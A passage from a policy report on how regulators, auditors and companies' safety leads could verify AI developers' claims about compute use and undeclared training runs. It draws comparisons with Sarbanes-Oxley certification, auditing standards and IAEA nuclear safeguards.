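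How useful a power meter is depends on what the company promised. Power data from all of Anthropic's clusters could provide some evidence that it had delayed its next large pretraining run. The data could not show that staff had waited 14 days before using a new model to build successors, because power use doesn't reveal what people ask a model to do. A meter would also have been of limited use for checking OpenAI's September pause, because ChatGPT reportedly kept running and the company had not promised to shut down whole clusters.

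### What works and what is still on paper

The table separates what people have built or tried from what they have only proposed.

| Tool | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Security features in some AI chips. UK AISI has used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit | Use across clusters that train or run the largest models |
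| Workload receipts | A limited open-source version. Anthropic has promised a prototype that ties a model's outputs to its weights | Receipts that cover everything a chip does |
| Re-running jobs | A prototype for checking inference, which Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented in May 2026. An earlier study led by Rinberg used a model with 30 billion parameters and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 | Routine checks of large training runs in a facility that both sides trust |
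| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs of inference, which have historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the inference | Real-time proofs for the most advanced models |
| Sealed enclosures with a second processor | Grants for research, including $4.1 million in 2024 | The complete system |
| Traffic fingerprinting | A software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second | A device for links of 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times faster |
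| Power sensors | Ordinary electricity meters, and early measurements of chips' power patterns | Estimates precise enough to make the accounts balance |

Other researchers have built hardware that does part of the job of traffic fingerprinting at 100 gigabits per second, so the gap there is smaller than it looks. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version of the sealed enclosures could be ready for existing chips in less than two years, but judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* still described many approaches as not ready to deploy at scale.

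These assessments are pessimistic partly because the researchers usually assume that a government and all its companies are working together to deceive the inspectors. A safety lead who doesn't know about a job on another team's cluster needs something much simpler. Before she signs, her company could compare its job registers with its electricity bills and chip inventory, which requires no new technology. If the registers left a lot of computing power unaccounted for, she would know that somebody was running something she hadn't heard about. A company determined to deceive her could falsify its internal records, so this check would mainly catch honest omissions.

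### Secrets, cost and control

To have its work re-run, a company has to provide its models, training data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. Inspectors may also need a sample of what customers typed, which creates a privacy problem. Baker and colleagues propose putting this material in a facility that both sides help to secure. The facility could take in large amounts of data but would release little more than a verdict on compliance.

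Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order", at least between rival states. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes keeping the evidence, even when encrypted, inside the company's own data centre and letting inspectors learn only what both sides have agreed to disclose. A national regulator has an easier task because it can promise confidentiality by law. Anthropic already lets METR's staff examine much of its internal information on its own systems.

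The same draft argues that companies and governments will accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 per chip, a price Baker and colleagues use, the 100,000-chip cluster costs $3 billion, so the limits would be $300 million and $30 million. Nobody has yet shown that a full system can meet these targets.

Re-running a sample is probably affordable. If the company divides its month of work into 100,000 equal segments, checking 300 of them takes 0.3% of the original computation. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s, working at the same efficiency, could finish in nine days. Putting a sensor on every chip would cost more. One sensor per rack would cost less but make the estimates less precise. Replacing existing chips with more secure ones would cost the most, an estimated $120 billion for 4 million H100s according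 to Baker and colleagues.

Critics can also object that verification gives too much power to whoever controls it. Petrie and colleagues' second processor, for example, could block jobs that break a rule as well as report on them, and a government could use it to shut down a company it disliked. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A regulator could avoid much of the risk by using tools that only record, and leaving penalties to the courts.

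### Hosts as witnesses

Firms that rent out computing power already keep records to bill their customers, so these records are available sooner than most of these tools. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examines how regulators could use such records. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, commissioned the study from outside experts, so its conclusions are not the Commission's official position.

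The records show how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. A customer with tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks was probably training a large model. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the rental period gives an upper limit on the computing used. Erben and colleagues consider this a limitation because the customer may have used much less.

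An upper limit can, however, be enough for an official to check a negative claim. If a host's records show that a company rented only 2,000 H100s for 30 days, the company could have done at most about $5\times10^{24}$ operations there, assuming full theoretical speed. It could not have trained a model above the EU's threshold on those chips in that time. The official wouldn't need to see the company's code or know what the jobs were for.

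Each host can vouch only for its own data centres, so an official would need records from every host the company uses. The evidence is also weaker if the host and the developer are closely linked or part of the same company, as when Google uses its own data centres. Jurisdiction is another obstacle, as Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their hosts for records as proof of compliance. A safety lead could also request these records before signing a certification.

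Regulators can also check a company's figures against each other. A developer can estimate the computing power used to train a model from the number of chips and hours used, or from the model's size and the amount of training data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This comparison might expose a badly understated training run, but not one that the company left out.

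### Clusters that nobody declared

To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues would start by identifying everyone with access to enough computing power to train a large model. Hosts might have to check who their largest customers are, who owns them and what they want the chips for, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could then look for customers that had released a model in the EU without notifying the authorities.

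They could also keep a map of large clusters and their owners, using public announcements, mandatory reports and chip makers' sales records. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations per second. At the speed used in the earlier example, the affiliate's 20,000 H100s have about a fifth of that capacity, so it would not have had to report them. To find clusters as small as the affiliate's, officials would need a much lower threshold and would have to collect information about many more companies.

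Erben and colleagues think such a map is feasible because few companies own enough chips and their clusters are fairly concentrated geographically. They would use satellite images, energy tracking and other remote monitoring mainly as a last resort, against high-risk companies suspected of persistently filing false reports. This partly answers the objection that governments would be spying on ordinary businesses. Baker and colleagues also treat satellite images only as a supplement. An image may show a large building with cooling equipment, but it can't show which company is using the chips inside or what the chips are computing.

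Scher and Thiergart think it is more reliable to track chips than to search for secret data centres. Only a few firms make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could in principle follow each chip from the factory until its owner destroys it. Chips already in circulation are harder to trace. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. The affiliate's 20,000 would be about 1% of that year's supply.

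A model's performance is another clue to how much computing power was used to train it, because larger training runs generally produce more capable models. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the computing used from test results. If a model performs far better than expected from its declared training, a regulator could ask why, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as a better training method. The check also requires access to the model, so it can't help with one that a company has trained in secret and uses only internally.

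At most AI companies, an undeclared cluster is more likely to be missing because the question didn't cover it than because somebody hid it. Waymo doesn't conceal that it trains models, but a Google representative asked about Google might reasonably leave out Waymo's clusters. An official could avoid this by asking for every cluster that the company and its affiliates own or rent, and every cluster where a partner or contractor runs the company's models. Sales records from chip makers and customer lists from hosts could then reveal gaps in the answer. In the earlier example, that question would add the affiliate's 20,000 chips to the inventory, and inspectors could account for them in the same way as the other 100,000.

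## What financial certification and nuclear inspection show

Someone still has to answer for all 120,000 of those chips, including the ones in a building the signer may never have visited. Chief executives of American public companies have had to vouch for their subsidiaries' accounts since 2002. Since the early 1990s, nuclear inspectors have had the related job of judging whether a government has left anything out of its declarations.

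### What a chief executive signs

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. Section 302, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that, based on their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading.

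The officers also certify that they have designed internal controls to make sure that people tell them material information about the company and its consolidated subsidiaries, whose accounts the parent combines with its own, usually because it controls them. This part omits the phrase "based on the officer's knowledge". An executive who never heard about a subsidiary's losses may still have certified the accounts truthfully, but she can't easily claim not to know whether she had a system for hearing about them. She must have evaluated the system within the 90 days before the report, and she must tell the auditors about its significant weaknesses and about any fraud, however small, that involves managers or other employees with a significant role in the system.

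Section 906, in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, adds criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the law's requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If she does so "willfully", the maximum is $5 million and 20 years. In the earlier formula for the value of a signature, section 302 raises $k$, the chance that a signer knows of a problem, and section 906 mainly raises $h$, the chance that she refuses to sign if she knows.

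A similar certificate for AI would have to come from the top of a corporate group, because section 302 has signers vouch only for their own company and its subsidiaries. The chief executive of Alphabet could sign for both Google DeepMind and Waymo, but the head of Google DeepMind could not sign for Waymo, which is a sister company. Nobody at OpenAI could sign for Microsoft, which is not its subsidiary, or for an outside firm that hosts OpenAI's chips.

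The Act doesn't specify how information should reach the two officers. Deloitte's *Refocus your 302 certification programs lens* notes that companies new to section 302 often ask who else should certify, and to what. A common answer is to have the head of every division and subsidiary sign a form before each report, confirming that the unit's figures are complete and correct and listing any exceptions. Some of these managers ask their own staff to sign first. The finance or legal department follows up on the exceptions before the two officers sign.

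At an AI company, each cluster's manager could sign a form stating that no job above a certain size had run there except those on an attached list. Suppose that managers would know about undeclared activity on their clusters 90% of the time and, when they knew, would report it on the form 80% of the time. A safety lead who relied entirely on the forms would then learn of 72% of undeclared activity instead of 30%. If she still refused to sign in 90% of the cases she knew about, the chance of undeclared activity given her signature would fall from 7.5% to 3.8%. If a quarter of undeclared activity took place on clusters whose managers never received a form, that chance would be 5.4%. Checking that every cluster's manager received a form is therefore as important as checking the answers.

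### Whether the first certificates told investors anything

Nobody can count the frauds that certification prevented, so economists have mostly studied share prices. They had a natural experiment. On 27 June 2002, a month before Congress passed the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the top two officers of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or to explain under oath why they couldn't. Most had until 14 August to comply. Section 302 took effect two weeks later, through the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*.

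If a signature gave investors good news, the company's shares should have risen more than their usual relationship with the market would predict. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem looked for such a rise at 688 companies with the August deadline and found none. Shares also did not fall significantly at the companies that failed to certify. The researchers called certification a "non-event".

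One likely reason is that investors already knew which companies were in trouble. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005) reports that every company that missed the August deadline was either in bankruptcy or had well-publicised accounting problems. More than 95% of companies signed on time, so a signature did little to distinguish one company from another.

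Griffin (2003) and his co-author David Lont disputed the "non-event" finding. They measured how much share prices moved in either direction and found unusually large movements around the SEC's order, the passage of the Act and the first certificates. They argued that Bhattacharya and colleagues had made an effect harder to detect by including the days around certification in their baseline for normal movement. But Griffin told the SEC that the movements reflected investors' uncertainty about the costs of the new rules. If so, they don't show that investors learned much about the accounts from the signatures. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) did find that the shares of certifying companies rose on average.

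Hirtle's own study is the most relevant to AI because it covers an industry that outsiders may find hard to see into. She examined 40 bank holding companies, all of which certified on time. Two of them, North Fork and Hibernia, signed first, on 31 July, and their shares rose by 2.2% to 2.45% more than expected. Shares of the banks that hadn't yet signed rose by 0.45% to 0.75% more than expected that day, apparently because investors now thought those banks would sign too. Each bank's combined unexpected gain from 31 July and its own certification day averaged 0.85% to 1%, or $85 million to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

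Hirtle's comparison group makes it less likely that investors were reacting to the Act, which became law on 30 July. The 25 next-largest bank holding companies, which the SEC's order didn't cover, showed no significant gain, although the Act would soon require them to certify as well. Her sample is small, however, and the two earliest signers had by far the largest gains. She also found a larger effect at banks that are harder to assess, for example because they can quickly change their assets.

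An AI company's safety certificate might similarly reassure investors or officials more than an ordinary manufacturer's accounts would. But share prices reflect what investors believe, and a false certificate can reassure them as much as a true one.

### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. Its founder, Richard Scrushy, was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy* accuses him of false certification, conspiracy, several kinds of fraud and money laundering. PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges* reports that fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, including five former chief financial officers who testified against him.

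Scrushy blamed the fraud on his subordinates, including all five of his finance chiefs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Former HealthSouth chief executive acquitted on all counts in fraud case*. CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reports that the jury deliberated for 21 days in 2005 before acquitting him on every count.

The verdict means that prosecutors failed to convince the jury beyond reasonable doubt, not that Scrushy knew nothing. It is also an imperfect test of the certification law. Legal analysts told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that the Sarbanes-Oxley charge was only one of 36 and that the case did not depend on it.

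Still, the case shows a weakness in relying on certificates from subordinates. Section 302 also requires the chief financial officer to sign, and five of HealthSouth's chief financial officers admitted taking part in the fraud. A form from any of them would have been worthless to an honest chief executive, and a dishonest one could have shown it to the jury as a defense. An AI company's safety lead would have the same problem if the managers of a hidden run also filled in the forms. She would need evidence that didn't pass through them, such as a host's invoices.

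Investors who sue over false accounts also have to show what the signer knew. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) explains that two federal appeals courts ruled that a section 302 certificate alone does not create a strong inference of "scienter", roughly an intent to deceive or severe recklessness. This seems reasonable, because every chief executive signs, so if the signature were enough, every serious accounting error would be evidence of a lie.

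A regulator could make it easier to establish what a signer knew by requiring her to attach a list of the registers she opened, the people she asked and the answers she received. If an undeclared run later came to light, the list would show whether she had missed it despite looking, ignored a warning or never asked, which would protect signers who had checked carefully.

### Three rules for activity the signer does not control

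Auditors regularly give an opinion on a group of companies whose managers they can't fully trust and whose sites they can't all visit. Suppose an AI company has the previous section's 100,000 H100s in its own data centre, an affiliate has 20,000 more, and the company rents another 30,000 from a host. The company's safety lead signs a statement that the attached list includes every large training run on these chips.

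International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 580 requires auditors to obtain signed statements, called written representations, from management. In the version for the UK and Ireland, the Financial Reporting Council states that these "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own" about anything they cover. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2022) repeats the rule. Even a reliable statement from management doesn't reduce the other evidence the auditor has to collect. Under the same rule, someone assessing an AI company would need to do just as much checking after the safety lead signed as before, such as searching the company's records for payments to hosting companies it hadn't mentioned.

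ISA 580 is stricter than Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which lets Apollo publish what an employee said once the company attests to it. An assessor bound by ISA 580 could still report that OpenAI had attested to the statement, but couldn't base a conclusion on the attestation alone.

The same standard requires managers to confirm that they have given the auditor all relevant information and recorded all transactions. If they refuse, or the auditor finds these statements unreliable, the auditor must decline to give any opinion on the accounts, according to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. This is because such a gap could affect any part of the accounts. Under an equivalent rule, an AI company that wouldn't confirm it had handed over every job register would get no overall conclusion from its assessor, even if every job the assessor had sampled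 was in order.

**Group audits.** When different auditors examine a group's subsidiaries, the auditing standard ISA 600 makes one auditor responsible for the whole. According to the *ISA 600 Group Audits Factsheet* from the IAASB, which writes the standards, this group auditor directs, supervises and reviews the others' work and judges whether they have collected enough evidence. ICAEW's *Reminders on group audit* notes that the revised standard counts the subsidiaries' auditors as members of the same team.

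For the AI company, a lead assessor would have to decide what the affiliate's assessor should look for among the affiliate's 20,000 chips, then review the results. The lead assessor couldn't just attach the affiliate's own clean report. OpenAI's outside assessors don't appear to work this way. METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire each have their own task, and the announced terms don't make any of them responsible for checking that the four tasks together cover the company. A run could therefore fall outside all four tasks without any assessor making a mistake.

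According to IAASB's *Group Audits*, the revision also aimed to clarify how auditors should handle entities the group doesn't control, and what to do when they can't get access to a subsidiary's managers or information. Both problems would arise often with AI companies, because they work through partnerships and joint data-centre projects.

For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls over matters such as data security. Many of these companies rely on outside hosts. Schneider Downs' *How subservice organizations are presented in SOC reports* explains that a company can either include a host's controls in the examination (the inclusive method) or have the report describe what the host does but exclude its controls (the carve-out method). Schellman, an audit firm, notes that companies can carve out a host when they aren't sure it will fully cooperate.

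In the example, the safety lead would have to state whether her assurance included the 30,000 rented chips. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could do about $3\times10^{25}$ operations in 30 days, three times the EU's threshold for its stricter rules. An assurance that excluded them could not support a claim that the company had no other large training run, but an official could learn from it which host to ask.

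Accountants also have a stricter model. A comparison published by the U.S. Department of Labor (2022) describes an examination of a company's whole cybersecurity programme, in which management is responsible for all the controls, including those that third parties operate, and has to describe them all. If a regulator adopted this rule for AI, the company would have to negotiate access with its hosts before anyone signed.

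### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries without nuclear weapons don't use nuclear material to make them. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a government declares its nuclear material and the agency checks the declaration. Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on whether material was missing from the declared facilities.

After the Gulf War that year, they discovered that Iraq had built a large undeclared programme. *IAEA safeguards additional protocol*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), gives two reasons they had missed it. Major parts were far from any declared site and had no obvious connection to one, so traditional inspections were very unlikely to find them. Other parts were at declared sites, in buildings that inspectors couldn't enter because routine inspections were limited to certain "strategic points".

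The distant sites are like an affiliate's unlisted data centre, and the closed buildings are like a company's other teams, whose jobs may share a cluster with the one an assessor is examining. An assessor who sees only one training run, as METR did at OpenAI, might learn nothing about what the neighbouring chips were used for.

Inspectors learned the extent of Iraq's programme under very unusual conditions, which a participant recalls in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards* as "dream conditions for verification". The UN Security Council had set these conditions in a ceasefire resolution, which Iraq accepted after losing a war.

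South Africa was more cooperative with inspectors. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, writes that the country secretly built seven nuclear explosive devices and had dismantled them by 1991. It disclosed them in 1993 and invited the IAEA to every site associated with the programme. The IAEA says its inspectors checked for omissions by going through the facilities' operating histories, comparing the declared sites and quantities with other information, and pursuing any inconsistencies. A plant's operating history indicates how much material it could have produced. Compute accounting similarly starts from how much work a set of chips could have done.

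The IAEA says this required more cooperation than even its later, tougher rules demand. Iraq was under extreme pressure and South Africa wanted to be believed, so neither is a good guide to how easily an inspector could establish that an ordinary AI company had declared everything. A company that has stopped a project and wants credit for it would be more like South Africa.

### The Additional Protocol

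Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's member governments confirmed that the agency had the right and the duty to check for undeclared material, though it still lacked many of the tools to do so. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* describes the agency's two goals as the correctness and completeness of a country's declarations, which are also the terms used in this report.

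It got more of them through the Additional Protocol, which dates from 15 May 1997. Countries can choose whether to adopt it, as Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *IAEA Additional Protocol* notes. Those that do accept several new obligations:

- They declare more than their nuclear material, including general plans for developing their nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017).
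- They report trade in listed nuclear equipment and materials.
- They give inspectors access to more places. For a location outside the declared sites, the agency has to give at least 24 hours' notice.
- They allow environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect dust or other material and look for traces of nuclear work.
- They process inspectors' visas within a month and make them valid for repeated visits over at least a year, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains.

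These measures let the agency assess a country as a whole. Suppose one government reports that it exported a machine for enriching uranium, but the importing country hasn't declared one. The agency can ask the importer for an explanation, examine satellite images of likely locations, and request access to one of them to take samples. It keeps investigating unless the evidence supports the importer's explanation.

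The proposals for tracing AI chips through sales records follow the same logic. A regulator could also ask companies for their construction plans, so that it would learn of a new cluster before anyone trained a model there.

If the agency finds no indication of diverted or undeclared material in a country that has both kinds of agreement, it concludes that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For a country without the protocol, its conclusion covers only declared material. An AI assessor could similarly limit its conclusions to declared runs if the company had shown it only those.

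As with a signature, a finding of "no indication" is valuable only if the inspectors would probably have found a problem had there been one. Two assessors could write identical conclusions after very different searches, so an official needs to know where each of them looked.

### Where the comparisons fail

Financial certificates depend on accounting standards that took decades to develop. Accountants still argue about difficult cases, but they have detailed rules on when a sale counts as revenue and when a parent must include a subsidiary. AI companies have no equivalent for computing power. In the earlier example, the same project counted as 7 units of computing under California's law and 20 under the rules that Casper and colleagues propose. A safety lead could honestly certify either figure, and an auditor would have little basis for calling it wrong.

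Even settled accounting standards didn't prevent the fraud at HealthSouth, but they made it possible to call its $2.7 billion overstatement false. The lack of such standards for AI matters less for claims that involve little judgement, such as how many chips a company rented from a particular host in October.

The nuclear comparison works best for hardware. Bomb makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, which, like advanced AI chips, are scarce and hard to produce. A company given 24 hours' notice of an inspection would struggle to remove 20,000 H100s, which would fill about 2,500 servers at the usual eight per server. It could stop a training job and delete the files much faster. Nuclear work often leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, while a deleted job may leave only a record of the electricity it used.

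The amount that matters is also more stable for nuclear material than for computing power. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb, and physics limits how far that figure can change. A computing cluster that is too small to declare this year could become large enough to matter in a few years if AI training methods improve, even if nobody adds a chip.

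Inspectors' powers differ too. The IAEA works under treaties and can report a country that breaks its agreement to the UN Security Council. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. The audits Illinois will require only test a company against its own framework, so they don't have to include a search for undeclared runs.

A national government could nevertheless have stronger powers over an AI company than the IAEA has over a country. Its legislature can require access as a condition of doing business, and its courts can order a search or make an employee testify. The IAEA had to wait for each government to accept the Additional Protocol. A regulator would face a similar difficulty if a company's chips were abroad, because an inspector looking for a missing training run could need another government's permission to enter the building.
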